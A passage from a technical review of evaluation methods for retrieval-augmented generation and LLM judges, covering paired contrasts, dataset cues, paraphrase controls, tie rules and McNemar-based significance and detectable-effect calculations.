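Most of the remaining claims had partial support. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the reversal, because repeating the check with shortened passages changed 19 of the RAG verdicts, while using the full passages changed 57. Cochran withdrew the reported wiki advantage, the explanation for it and a recommendation to use the wiki for better-supported citations.

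The corrected scorer still often disagreed with the human annotators. The two annotators agreed with each other on whether 94 of the 100 claims had full support. GPT-5.4 agreed with them on 54 and 50 claims with shortened passages, and on 69 and 65 with the full text. Cochran had required at least 70% agreement and a kappa of at least 0.40, so the scorer failed against both annotators. Settling the annotators' disagreements could have raised its agreement to 70% at most, but Cochran did not settle them.

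In every remaining disagreement, the annotators thought the passage supported the claim, while GPT-5.4 called the support partial or, in a few cases, found a contradiction. It therefore had no false accepts in this sample, and its false-reject rate was about 40%. The judges in *GroundedGEO* mostly made the opposite error. GPT-5.4 and the annotators had the same instructions to be strict about details that went beyond the passage, so those instructions alone don't explain why GPT-5.4 was stricter.

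Applying the same correction to both systems would not fix the scores. With the error rates from the first annotator's labels, the formula gives a true support rate of about 89% for RAG and 69% for the wiki, but that annotator found 78% for both. GPT-5.4 apparently rejected supported claims more often when they came from the wiki. An auditor comparing two systems should therefore estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

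The human labels don't show that either system's citations were better. Both annotators found more unsupported claims from RAG, but the difference could be due to chance. The analysis checked the wiki's claims only against the wiki's own pages, which may not report the original papers accurately.

### From judging passages to choosing a system

Even when a judge's verdicts are meaningful, decisions based on them may not be sound. Ghosh and colleagues call this the validity-composition problem. The idea applies the principle from measurement theory that researchers must validate a test for each use.

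They had GPT-4.1 grade whether passages contained evidence that helped answer a question, rather than merely being about the same topic. They then tested five uses of these grades:

| Use of the grades | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare search systems | The ranking changed on all five test collections, and the top system changed on four |
| Train a search system | No reliable improvement on any of three collections |
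| Choose a search system for new questions | Better answers with one of two prompts |
| Predict answer quality on new questions | All 60 linear models did worse than guessing the average |
| Filter passages before a model answers | Better answers according to one judge, but not another |

The stricter standard changed the rankings, but removing the same number of relevant passages at random often changed them just as much. TREC-COVID, which covers the coronavirus, was the only collection where the change was clearly larger than random removal would usually produce. A stricter standard matters most when it affects competing systems unequally, as it did there. One search system had earned 47.5% of its original score from passages that failed the new standard, and another had earned only 13.6%.

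Ghosh and colleagues next used the grades to choose among 11 systems on 18 TREC questions, picking the best system on some questions and testing it on the others. With their main prompt, choosing by evidence rather than relevance made almost no difference to the answers. When the prompt also asked the model to cover more distinct facts, choosing by evidence raised the share of essential facts in the answers by 5.8 percentage points as judged by Qwen3-30B, and by 3.2 points as judged by Claude Sonnet 5. Better evidence may help only if the prompt tells the model to make full use of it.

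In the last test, Ghosh and colleagues kept the search system fixed and used the grades to filter its passages, with random filtering as a control. Annotators found useful evidence in 14 of the 15 passages they checked that only the grade-based filter had kept. For passages that only the random filter had kept, they found it in 11 or 12 of 15, depending on the annotator. The researchers conclude that their filter improved the evidence. The result favors their filter, but a difference of two or three passages could easily be due to chance.

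The two judges also disagreed when they scored the resulting answers. Qwen's scores showed that the evidence filter raised the share of essential facts by 2.9 percentage points compared with random filtering, while Claude's scores for the same answers showed no change. The judges agreed on whether the filter had helped or hurt for only 8 of the 18 questions. A developer's decision to adopt the filter could therefore depend on which judge they used.

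## What else differs between the two sides of a pair

The reasoning behind a paired contrast has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The two sides differ only in whether the evidence supports an answer.
2. The system's output differs between the two sides.
3. The difference in support therefore caused the difference in output.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that search in several steps, explicitly relies on this reasoning. It deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, reruns the agent from that point, and attributes any change in what the agent does to the deleted document "and to nothing else". But deleting a document also shortens the list and moves every later document up a place. The rerun can also differ by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions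 Matter*, also rerun agents from a saved decision. They restore the search tools to the same state for both runs, but still treat a single pair as a noisy measurement and rely on averages.

The first premise matters just as much when the pairs test a judge or a sufficiency scorer, because either can do well by relying on a cue, which is an unintended difference between the two sides. For example, if the sufficient sides tend to be longer, a scorer can do well by measuring length.

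### Deletion, substitution and question swap

Chen and colleagues describe three ways to make the insufficient side of a pair. Applied to the Parasite question, each leaves a different cue:

| Construction | Question | Passages | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the sufficient side) | When was Parasite's director born? | Director, birth year | |
| Deletion | The same | Director | One passage instead of two |
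| Substitution | The same | Director, award | Different words in the passages |
| Question swap | Where was Parasite's director born? | Director, birth year | "Where" instead of "when" |

Deletion removes a passage that the answer needs. A system might then decline to answer because it noticed the gap, or because it tends to decline when it sees few passages. The number of passages is a weaker cue if it already varies a lot. In NeoQA, the dataset of invented news events, a question can come with one to 120 articles, so the count reveals little about whether a passage was deleted.

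Substitution replaces the needed passage with a distractor, which keeps the number of passages the same. But replacing the birth-year passage with the one about the award also removes the word "born". A program that only searched for that word would choose the correct side of this pair without checking for a date. The distractor's position can also be a cue if the software always puts it in the same place, so Chen and colleagues shuffled the passages.

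A question swap keeps the passages identical, so they can't explain a difference in the output, but the question alone might. If "where" questions are more often unanswerable in a dataset, a scorer can learn to give them lower scores without using the passages.

Swapping the question is riskier still in a live system, because a new question triggers a new search. Even rewording can change the results. In *Out of Style* (2025), translating questions into another language and back lowered answer-match scores by 22% to 34% on four datasets. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reports that agreement between a system's recommendations was 21 to 32 percentage points lower after cosmetic rewording than when the same question was run again. The websites retrieved also varied between runs of the same question. An auditor who wants to change only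 the question therefore has to save the retrieved passages and supply them with both questions.

A fourth method edits a fact inside a passage, for example by changing Bong's birth year from 1969 to 1971. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) first gathers the sentences that depend on the fact, such as one giving Bong's age when *Parasite* came out, so that the old value doesn't survive elsewhere. It then chooses a plausible new value of the same type and rewrites only those sentences. Automatic checks confirm that the answer has changed, that nothing still supports the old one and that the edit has introduced no contradiction. This method preserves the number of passages and most of their words. But because the edited passage supports a new answer, the method tests which answer the system follows and can't show whether it detects missing evidence.

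### How well simple cues work

Chen and colleagues measured how often a simple cue alone picks out the sufficient side of a pair. They used pairwise accuracy, the measure they also used to evaluate RINSE, their sufficiency scorer.

The choice of replacement question greatly affects scores on SQuAD 2.0. A program that only counts how many of the question's words appear in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable question was unrelated to the passage. It scored 0.573, near chance, when the dataset's annotators had written the unanswerable question about that passage.

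The table gives the results for four cues on the six datasets. For the last two cues, the second figure is the score after Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both sides.

| Dataset | Passage count | Question alone | Lowest coverage | Passages alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.577 → 0.535 | 0.500 → 0.484 |
| IIRC | 0.891 | 0.691 | 0.248 → 0.500 | 0.839 → 0.665 |
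| NeoQA | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.489 → 0.500 | 0.568 → 0.515 |
| HotpotQA | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.941 → 0.510 | 0.763 → 0.743 |
| MuSiQue | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.524 → 0.502 | 0.759 → 0.768 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.939 → 0.544 | 0.500 → 0.490 |

"Question alone" and "passages alone" are simple classifiers that learn which words tend to go with sufficient evidence. One is given only the question and the other only the passages, so neither can check whether the passages answer the question. "Lowest coverage" computes the share of the question's words that each passage contains, giving rare words more weight, and keeps the lowest share in the set. A score well below 0.5, such as the 0.248 on IIRC, is also informative because the cue would work if reversed.

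One of these cues comes close to RINSE and another beats it. On IIRC, choosing the side with more passages scored 0.891, compared with 0.926 for RINSE. On HotpotQA, lowest coverage scored 0.941 and RINSE scored 0.853. This is because the distractors had little to do with the questions. A typical distractor covered 4.6% of the question's weighted words, while the passage it replaced covered 44.8%.

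On HotpotQA, adding 20 passages to both sides hides the difference between them from the lowest-coverage cue but doesn't remove it. One of the added passages usually has the lowest coverage on both sides, so the two sides tie in 97.9% of pairs and the cue's score falls to 0.510. The distractor is still there, however, and the classifier that sees only the passages scored 0.743 even with the additions.

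Filtering has similar limits. For the new Wikipedia articles, Chen and colleagues ran three rounds of filtering, each removing the 8% of question groups whose labels were easiest to predict from the question's wording. A classifier given only the questions still scored 0.656 on the remaining groups.

A cue can be strong without the scorer using it. RINSE's score on HotpotQA barely changed when the 20 passages were added, so RINSE can't have relied much on lowest coverage. Word coverage is also partly a legitimate signal, since passages that never mention what the question asks about often lack the answer. But when words and answers disappear together, we can't tell from a high score whether the scorer relied on the words or the answers.

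### Matching pairs on a cue

To find out how much a cue contributes, Chen and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both sides match on it. If the scorer still does well on those pairs, that cue can't be the reason.

| Dataset | What both sides share | Pairs kept | RINSE, all pairs → matched | GPT-6 Luna, all pairs → matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Lowest coverage | 771 of 8,234 | 0.853 → 0.776 | 0.764 → 0.709 |
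| IIRC | Number of passages | 414 of 3,653 | 0.926 → 0.773 | 0.813 → 0.774 |
| NeoQA | Number of supporting passages | 832 of 102,876 | 0.773 → 0.644 | 0.676 → 0.567 |
| MuSiQue | Answer's wording is present | 1,796 of 8,000 | 0.813 → 0.835 | 0.788 → 0.730 |

RINSE stayed well above chance in every subset, so none of these cues fully explains its results. But on IIRC, its lead over GPT-6 Luna disappeared on pairs whose two sides had the same number of passages. Much of that lead apparently came from the number of passages or from something that varies with it. The matched pairs may also be harder for other reasons, since GPT-6 Luna did worse on them too.

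Each subset controls only one cue, and matching pairs on one cue can widen the difference in another. In 831 of the 832 matched NeoQA pairs, the sufficient side had fewer passages. A 1.5-billion-parameter model asked whether the documents were sufficient scored 0.112 on these pairs. It ranked the wrong side higher almost nine times in ten, perhaps because that side had more passages.

Matching on both cues at once would leave at most one NeoQA pair out of more than 100,000. An auditor therefore has to choose between matching pairs closely and keeping enough of them to measure anything. Matching also controls only for differences that someone has thought to measure.

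### Why every edit changes more than its target

Even if two sides match on every known cue, their wording must differ, because changing a fact in a text requires changing the text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from research on cause and effect. The edit combines the change the researcher wants to study with incidental changes in words and sentence structure. The same change of meaning can also be written in many ways, and a model may react differently to each.

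Some tests described earlier had this problem. The sentence that Chen, Qian and colleagues inserted into a model's reasoning combined a false statement with something like an order, and the two main ForceBench prompts contained different questions for the judge.

Yang and colleagues' main example concerns bias in medicine. They took 919 exam questions that each describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, leaving out questions where gender was clinically relevant. They changed the patient's gender and recorded how often the model's answer changed. For comparison, they reworded a sentence in each question without changing its meaning, altering about as much text as the gender change did.

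effect beyond rewording = answers changed by the gender swap − answers changed by rewording

8-billion-parameter model: 14.9% − 14.1% = 0.8 percentage points

70-billion-parameter model: 7.4% − 6.0% = 1.4 percentage points

For the smaller model, the difference between the effects of gender and rewording could easily be due to chance, so 14.9% is weaker evidence of sensitivity to gender than it looks on its own. The larger model responded slightly more to gender than to rewording, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

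The reworded version has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with, because larger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked a small model whether patients could manage their condition at home, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of its answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. Comparing a one-word edit with a heavily rewritten paragraph could therefore hide a real effect.

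### How much of the evidence for bias survived

Yang and colleagues next returned to MedPerturb, which had reported that patients' gender and writing style influence medical advice from language models. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions about care, two models and five measures of change. Only 5 tests showed a larger effect than rewording did, and all 5 involved one small model and edits that made the language more colorful.

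Many of the 120 combinations may never have shown an effect, so this result doesn't mean that 115 established effects vanished. The tests could also have missed real effects, because each used only 100 cases and the threshold was strict to account for the number of tests. The surviving effects are less secure than they look, because the colorful edits sometimes rewrote so much of the text that the paraphrases couldn't match them. In those cases, the comparison version was edited less.

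Running the same prompt repeatedly is not an adequate substitute for rewording it. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than repeated runs did, but 12 of those 14 showed no effect beyond that of rewording. Repeated runs measure only how much the output varies by chance, not how the model reacts to new wording. The two tests also used different statistics, so comparing against rewording instead of repeated runs may not account for all 12.

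A comparison this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues included a positive control, an edit that should change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than after rewording. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect and the fifth was borderline.

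The method also confirmed a subtler gender bias. The researchers gave two models 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female cut the models' odds of "professor" by about 40%. This hardly ever changed the answer, because the models usually gave one answer a very high probability. For the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. An audit that only counts changed answers could therefore miss a consistent shift in the model's probabilities.

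Paraphrases are an imperfect comparison because they can change the meaning. If rewording a patient's description makes a symptom sound more serious, the model has good reason to change its answer. The comparison figure is then too high, and a real effect of gender has to be unusually large to exceed it. Yang and colleagues accept this limitation and interpret a null result as "indistinguishable from rewording", which is a weaker claim than "no effect".

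Similar rates can also hide different behaviour. A gender swap and a rewording could each change 14% of answers, but the swap might push them consistently towards one diagnosis while the rewording pushes them in random directions. Yang and colleagues' test on the biographies avoids this problem because it measures the direction of the change.

### Whether this applies to retrieved passages

These experiments edited descriptions of people in the prompt and gave the models no retrieved passages. They therefore don't show that models are equally sensitive when an auditor edits a passage, and the evidence from RAG suggests that the problem may be smaller there.

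In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same retrieved documents in 14 forms, including the originals, paraphrases, summaries and lists of facts. Accuracy depended most on whether the transformed document still contained the answer. Among forms that usually kept the answer, wording and structure had limited effect. But accuracy can stay the same while some answers become correct and others become wrong, so this result doesn't show how many answers rewording would change.

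Jain and Vedam removed, replaced or duplicated one passage, but did not test a paraphrased version. They argue that their results reflect the loss of useful evidence rather than an unstable reaction to any change in the prompt, because the model did much worse with no passages. That comparison shows that retrieval helps, but not how the model reacts to a harmless edit. Their duplication test is a better check, because adding a second copy reduced accuracy much less than removing or replacing the passage, and general sensitivity to edits is unlikely to explain that difference.

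Predicting the exact new answer also makes a test more convincing. *RAG-Stress* (2026) compares answers from a clean passage with answers from an edited one that points to a chosen wrong answer. On questions the models had answered correctly in a baseline run, Llama moved from the right answer to the chosen wrong one in 55.4% of 2,028 comparisons, and Qwen in 56.1% of 1,554. With clean passages, the models almost never gave the chosen wrong answer. Sensitivity to wording might make a model change its answer, but it wouldn't explain why the answer so often changed to the chosen one.

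### A retrieval audit with four arms

An auditor can build these comparisons into a RAG test by giving the system four versions, or arms, of each item. For the Parasite question, the original arm might contain the director, birth-year and award passages. The others each change one passage:

- The paraphrase arm rewords the birth-year passage as "Bong Joon-ho's year of birth was 1969".
- The irrelevant-replacement arm replaces the award passage with one about the film's music.
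- The support-replacement arm replaces the birth-year passage with that same passage about the music.

Each of the four arms contains three passages. Only the fourth arm lacks the birth year, so the system should answer 1969 in the first three and decline to answer in the fourth.

Suppose an auditor runs this on 200 questions and runs the original arm twice to see how much the answers vary by chance. These numbers are invented:

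| Arm | Same answer as the first run | Declined | Different answer | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 192 | 3 | 5 | 4% |
| Supporting passage paraphrased | 178 | 8 | 14 | 11% |
| Irrelevant passage replaced | 182 | 6 | 12 | 9% |
| Supporting passage replaced | 108 | 62 | 30 | 46% |

With only the original and the last arm, the auditor would attribute all 46% to the loss of support. The other arms suggest that some of those answers would have changed anyway:

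beyond rewording: 46% − 11% = 35 percentage points

beyond replacing a passage: 46% − 9% = 37 percentage points

Most of the effect remains, so loss of support is the likely explanation. If the last arm had changed only 13% of the answers, 2 to 4 points more than the controls did, the auditor would have had little reason to think that support mattered.

The system declined to answer 62 times when the supporting passage was missing, compared with 8 and 6 times in the two control arms, so it often detected the gap. It kept its original answer on 108 questions, perhaps because it had learned the answer in training or found it in another passage.

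The subtraction is only a rough guide because the effects measured in the arms aren't strictly additive. The system may be sensitive to wording on the same questions for which it needs the supporting passage. The two controls also don't cover every difference between the two sides of a pair. The birth-year passage probably resembles the question more than the award passage does, so removing it also removes more of the question's words. To reduce this difference, the auditor could replace "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969" with "Bong Joon-ho was born in Daegu", which keeps nearly all the words but leaves out the year.

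An auditor should also check that a paraphrase still supports the answer before counting it as harmless, as Ross and colleagues tested for each of their transformed documents. Using several paraphrases would show whether the result depends on one odd choice of words. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) prepares five for each document. It also uses a reworded copy even when it supplies only one document, so comparing that condition with the original document separates the effect of rewording from that of repetition.

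### Comparing retrieval on with retrieval off

The simplest RAG comparison runs the same question with and without retrieved passages. It is also one of the least controlled, because removing the passages also changes the prompt's length and often its instructions.

Okenla, Maurice and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, used this comparison to evaluate a maternal-health assistant that runs on a phone without an internet connection. For 74 of 150 questions, the search found passages that passed its checks. The model, Gemma 4 E2B, answered those 74 questions with and without the passages. A judge model scored both answers and decided what effect the passages had:

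| Label | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | The answer was better, and a fitting passage supported the difference | 11 |
| Neutral | The answers were comparable | 52 |
| Negative | Irrelevant or excessive material from a passage made the answer worse | 4 |
| Unassessable | Part of the answer was worse, but the record didn't show that the passage caused it | 7 |

One of the negative cases asked which maternal and newborn records to keep. The search returned advice about nutrition, and the model answered about diet. The link between the search results and the answer is easy to see because the unwanted material appears there.

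The unassessable cases are less clear. In one, the passage correctly advised contacting a clinic promptly about itching at night, but the model told the user to mention it at the next visit. In another, about convulsions, the search returned a passage about diabetes. The answer contained nothing from that passage but was less useful than the one written without it.

Keeping an "unassessable" label is good practice because it lets an audit record that an answer got worse without claiming why. But the label applies only to answers that got worse. An answer that got better counted as improved if a fitting passage supported the difference, even though something else might have caused the gain. The count of 11 improvements to 4 harms may therefore overstate retrieval's benefit. If retrieval caused all seven unassessable cases, there would be 11 harms, as many as there were improvements.

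The version without retrieval lacked both the passages and an instruction about how to use evidence, so the missing instruction could also have contributed to any difference in results. A third version with the instruction but no passages would help separate the two effects.

The average scores show no clear benefit or harm from retrieval. On a scale from 0 to 4, usefulness was 0.041 points lower with retrieval, with an uncertainty range from 0.243 points lower to 0.149 higher. When Okenla and colleagues left out the four negative pairs, usefulness was 0.029 points higher with retrieval. They rightly warn that this figure is biased because they chose which pairs to exclude after seeing the results.

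### Whether a contrast carries over to another interface

Auditors often run a small, controlled test and hope the result will hold in the product people use. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, tested whether it does by having models read a set of documents favoring office work or a mirrored set favoring remote work, then make six decisions about company policy. Usman scored each decision 0 for the office, 1 for a mixture and 2 for remote work. The effect is the difference in average score between the two sets.

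In a preliminary test, Usman checked whether the choice of documents mattered or only their order. Showing Llama 3.2 3B a set in which most documents favored office work changed 34 of its 50 decisions from remote work to a mixture of the two. Showing it one balanced set in different orders had little or no effect. Gemma 4 chose the mixture in all 300 trials. When a model has only three options, a contrast can't reveal a shift too small to change its choice.

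The main comparison then tested seven open models. They read five documents, 45 others in a simulated social media feed where they reacted to each post, or the same 45 as a single file of retrieved documents, as a RAG system might supply them. Larger numbers in the table mean the documents moved the model's decisions further in the direction the documents favored.

| Model | Five documents | 45 documents in a feed | The same 45 as retrieved documents |
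|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 0.683 | 0.825 | 1.017 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.683 | 0.667 | 0.533 |
| Nemotron 3 | 0.567 | 0.650 | 0.825 |
| Granite 4 | 0.567 | 0.617 | 0.817 |
| Apertus | 0.283 | 0.358 | 0.558 |
| LFM2.5 | 0.058 | 0.133 | 0.108 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.117 | 0.092 | 0.333 |

The models most affected in the feed also tended to be the most affected by the retrieved documents (rank correlation 0.75, where 1 means an identical order), although GPT-OSS fell from second place to fifth. The sizes of the effects were less consistent, and the effect on GLM-4.7 more than tripled with the retrieved documents. A result from one interface might therefore help an auditor choose which models to test further, but it is a poor estimate of how strongly evidence will influence a model in another interface.

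The five-document test predicted the results for the feed well. On three models that Usman had held out to check the method, it flagged 9 of the 13 decisions that were easy to influence and no others. It predicted the results for the retrieved documents less well, with a correlation of 0.63 that was not statistically significant. Seven models are too few to establish whether that relationship is real, and all the documents were synthetic arguments about a single topic.

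When the retrieved documents favored the two sides equally, the models' decisions still differed from their decisions without documents by 0.117 to 0.483 points on average. Comparing retrieval on with retrieval off therefore measures the effect of having documents as well as the effect of their content.

Usman also tested three versions of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex software. Five documents moved GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions about where to hire by 0.45 points, but 45 documents moved them by only 0.05. None of the 18 effects measured with 45 documents was clearly different from zero. An auditor who ran only the five-document test would have greatly overestimated how easily one-sided evidence could steer these systems.

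## How to count pairs and how small a difference they can detect

After running a set of pairs, an auditor has to score the results and decide whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance. Both steps depend on what counts as a single result. EviScope, a test Deswal released in September 2026, has four versions of each of its 40 questions: sufficient, noisy (with irrelevant passages added), insufficient and conflicting. An auditor could treat these as 160 separate results or as 40 groups of four.

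### Requiring success on all four versions

EviScope's main score, quartet consistency, uses the groups. A question counts only if the system handles all four versions correctly, which includes citing the right source when it answers:

quartet consistency = questions with success on all four versions / all questions

Qwen2.5 7B had the same answer accuracy, 0.738, with both of Deswal's prompts. Its quartet consistency was 0.50 (20 of 40 questions) with the plain prompt, but 0.15 (6 of 40) with the prompt that told it to classify the evidence first.

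The other published scores show where the plain prompt lost its 20 questions. It failed on 10 when it had only the supporting passage, on another 3 when irrelevant passages were added, and on 7 only because it didn't flag the conflict. The classifying prompt also handled both answerable versions for 27 questions, but it abstained correctly on only 8, so its quartet consistency couldn't have been higher than 0.20.

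For Llama 3.1 8B, a developer who looked only at answer accuracy would have adopted the classifying prompt, which raised it from 0.700 to 0.850. But the prompt also lowered quartet consistency from 0.375 to 0.100, because the model answered 77.5% of the conflicting versions as if nothing were wrong.

Quartet consistency is a strict measure. A system that succeeded on each of the four versions 90% of the time, independently, would score only 0.66. The measure also weights all failures equally, although reporting a conflict that doesn't exist is probably less harmful than giving an unsupported answer. An auditor should publish the success rate for each version next to the combined score.

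### Counting the questions on which two systems differ

To compare the prompts, an auditor can sort the 40 questions by which prompt succeeded. These are the counts for Qwen:

| | Classifying prompt succeeded | Classifying prompt failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt succeeded** | 5 | 15 |
| **Plain prompt failed** | 1 | 19 |

The 24 questions on which both prompts succeeded or both failed don't help to decide which is better. The other 16 are discordant pairs, on which one succeeded and the other failed. If the prompts were equally good, each discordant pair would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test computes how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then occur:

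p = 2 × (number of ways to get at most *k* heads in *n* tosses) / 2ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of discordant pairs and *k* is the smaller of the two counts. For the three models that Deswal tested, this gives:

Qwen, 15 against 1: p = 2 × (1 + 16) / 65,536 = 0.00052

Llama, 13 against 2: p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105) / 32,768 = 0.0074

Gemini 3.5 Flash, 1 against 0: p = 2 × 1 / 2 = 1.0

The results for Qwen and Llama are unlikely to be due to chance, even with the threshold lowered to 0.017 to allow for three tests. Gemini had too few discordant pairs for the test to find a difference. Five pairs that all favor one side give p = 0.063, so a result below the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least six.

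Many programs use an approximate version of the test, which can give a different verdict from the exact test when the p-value is near the threshold. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on 10,042 questions, where their scores differed by 0.46 percentage points. The approximate test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054. These values are nearly equal as evidence of a difference, but they fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold, so an auditor who has to report a verdict should choose the test in advance.

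A paired test can detect a difference between two scores even when their separate confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap is no substitute. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026), a model given eight evenly spaced video frames answered 46.2% of 900 questions correctly. Adding a speech transcript before the question raised this to 50.7%. By my calculation, the separate 95% intervals overlap, running from 43.0% to 49.5% and from 47.4% to 53.9%. With the transcript, 100 wrong answers became right and 60 right answers became wrong, and the exact test on those counts gives p = 0.002. The separate intervals are wide partly because the questions vary in difficulty. This variation affects both scores in the same way, so it largely cancels out in a paired comparison.

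### The smallest difference a test would usually find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would usually find. With a threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of finding the difference, it is approximately:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(discordant share / number of items)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80%. One of Lin's comparisons had 200 questions, and the two methods of choosing frames gave discordant results on 35 of them, or 17.5%:

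2.8 × √(0.175 / 200) = 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points

This is larger than the difference needed for a significant result. With 35 discordant pairs, a split of 24 to 11, an observed difference of 6.5 points, is enough for significance on the exact test. But if the true difference were only 6.5 points, the observed difference would fall below that by chance about half the time.

Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many questions. With the same discordant share, an auditor would need about 1,500 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. The table applies the formula to other cases, except those with fewer than ten discordant pairs.

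| Discordant share | 40 questions | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Too few pairs | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10% | Too few pairs | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 20% | Too few pairs | 8.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 40% | 28 points | 12.5 points | 5.6 points |

Qwen's results in EviScope fall in the bottom left cell. A test with 40 questions could detect the drop from 0.50 to 0.15, but it would usually miss a 10- or 15-point difference, which would still matter to a developer.

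The approximation fails when few pairs are discordant. In another of Lin's comparisons, only 5 of 200 questions were discordant, and the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 3.1 points. But the difference could be at most 2.5 points, even if all five questions favored the same side. The formula gives a difference larger than the sample allows whenever fewer than eight pairs are discordant. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, recommend the exact test or the slightly less strict mid-p test for small samples. They also list the formula's assumptions: that the items are independent, that a system gives the same output each time, and that the auditor knows the discordant share or can set an upper limit on it beforehand.

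Zhuang and colleagues' own study shows why the last assumption matters. They compared language models with compressed versions of the same models on 500 questions per benchmark, and the largest drop in accuracy was 3.2 points. The minimum detectable effect is 4.0 points if 10% of the questions were discordant and 2.8 points if 5% were. They hadn't kept the individual answers, so they couldn't tell which figure applied or run a paired test. An auditor should save the result for every item, not just the totals.

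### When a test finds no difference

A result with p above 0.05 may mean that there is no difference, or that the test was too small to find one. The 35 discordant pairs in Lin's first comparison split almost evenly, 18 to 17, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −5.5 to +6.5 points. Published gains from better frame selection are usually between 1 and 5 points, so the comparison could have missed a gain of that size.

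To argue that two systems are about equally good, an auditor has to state how large a difference would matter and show that the data exclude it. The usual equivalence test requires the 90% interval for the difference to lie within the chosen margin. On all 900 questions, the interval for the difference between Lin's frame-selection method and even spacing ran from −1.2 to +3.7 points, which rules out a difference of 5 points but not one of 3.

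With Gemini, the prompts gave different results on only one question. That is better evidence that they are equivalent than the p-value of 1.0, even though no p-value can be higher. But the 95% interval for the share of discordant questions extends to about 13%, so the prompts could still differ noticeably on a larger set.

The interval for the difference is more useful for interpreting a null result than the chance that the test would have found a difference as large as the one observed, which some auditors calculate. That chance only restates the p-value, so it can't show whether the test was large enough. Kotawala warns against using it to argue that a ranking is true or false.

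Small tests can also exaggerate the differences they find. When the model saw one frame, Lin's selection method was 10.0 points better on the first 200 questions (p = 0.009) but only 2.7 points better on all 900 (p = 0.13). With eight frames, the method was 1.2 points better overall. Lin drew 20,000 random sets of 200 questions from the eight-frame results, and the method scored worse in 35.8% of them. The difference was significant in only 2.8% of the sets.

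### Ties between the two sides

The McNemar test needs a success or failure for each item, but a judge can give both sides of a pair the same score. ForceBench, which pairs a warranted claim with an overstated one, counts a tie as a violation, while pairwise accuracy gives it half credit. *Ties Matter* (2023), which compares automatic scores with human ratings, proposes giving credit for a tie only when the human ratings are also tied. One claim in a ForceBench pair is always too strong, so no tie would earn credit under that rule.

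The main ForceBench results do not separate ties from reversals, in which the judge prefers the overstated claim. For the prompt that names the five axes of strength, the split can be worked out from the two published measures. Four judges each scored 198 pairs, giving 792 results, of which 598 were in the right order. Each claim scored 1 or 0, so the average difference is the number of correct orderings minus the number of reversals, divided by 792:

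0.754 × 792 ≈ 597 = 598 − reversals

This leaves 1 reversal and 193 ties. The ties include any pair for which a judge gave no usable answer, because Wang and colleagues recorded these as violations with no difference in score. The rule for ties therefore has a large effect on how good the judges look:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 598 / 792 | 75.5% |
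| Get half credit | (598 + 96.5) / 792 | 87.7% |
| Leave out | 598 / 599 | 99.8% |

Counting ties as failures may also help explain why word overlap beat the judges that were asked about support in general. Under that rule, word overlap ordered 67.2% of pairs correctly and the judges 52.8%. If word overlap's finely graded scores never tied and 228 of the judges' 374 violations were ties, giving half credit for each tie would make the two results equal.

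Because the general prompt allows half-point scores, it is impossible to recover exactly how many of its violations were ties. The published averages are consistent with about 65 to 374 ties, which would give the judges between 57% and 76% if ties earned half credit. Nearly all the violations under the other prompt were ties, so I suspect that many of the violations here were too, and that the tie rule accounts for at least part of word overlap's lead.

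Counting ties as failures is still reasonable for ForceBench, but an auditor should report correct orderings, ties and reversals separately. The auditor should also split ties by whether the judge accepted both claims, which lets overstatements through, or rejected both, which flags wording that the passage warrants.

No single rule for counting ties is neutral between judges that tie at different rates. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) reports that tie rates vary considerably between scoring methods and that human ratings on coarse scales tie especially often.

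### Random variation between runs

A language model can answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. If it is correct half the time, two runs of the same system will be discordant on that question half the time. This variation doesn't favor either system, so it doesn't bias the McNemar test, but it adds discordant pairs and makes real differences harder to find.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from the variation that comes from choosing one set of questions rather than another. For a paired comparison, the two combine like this:

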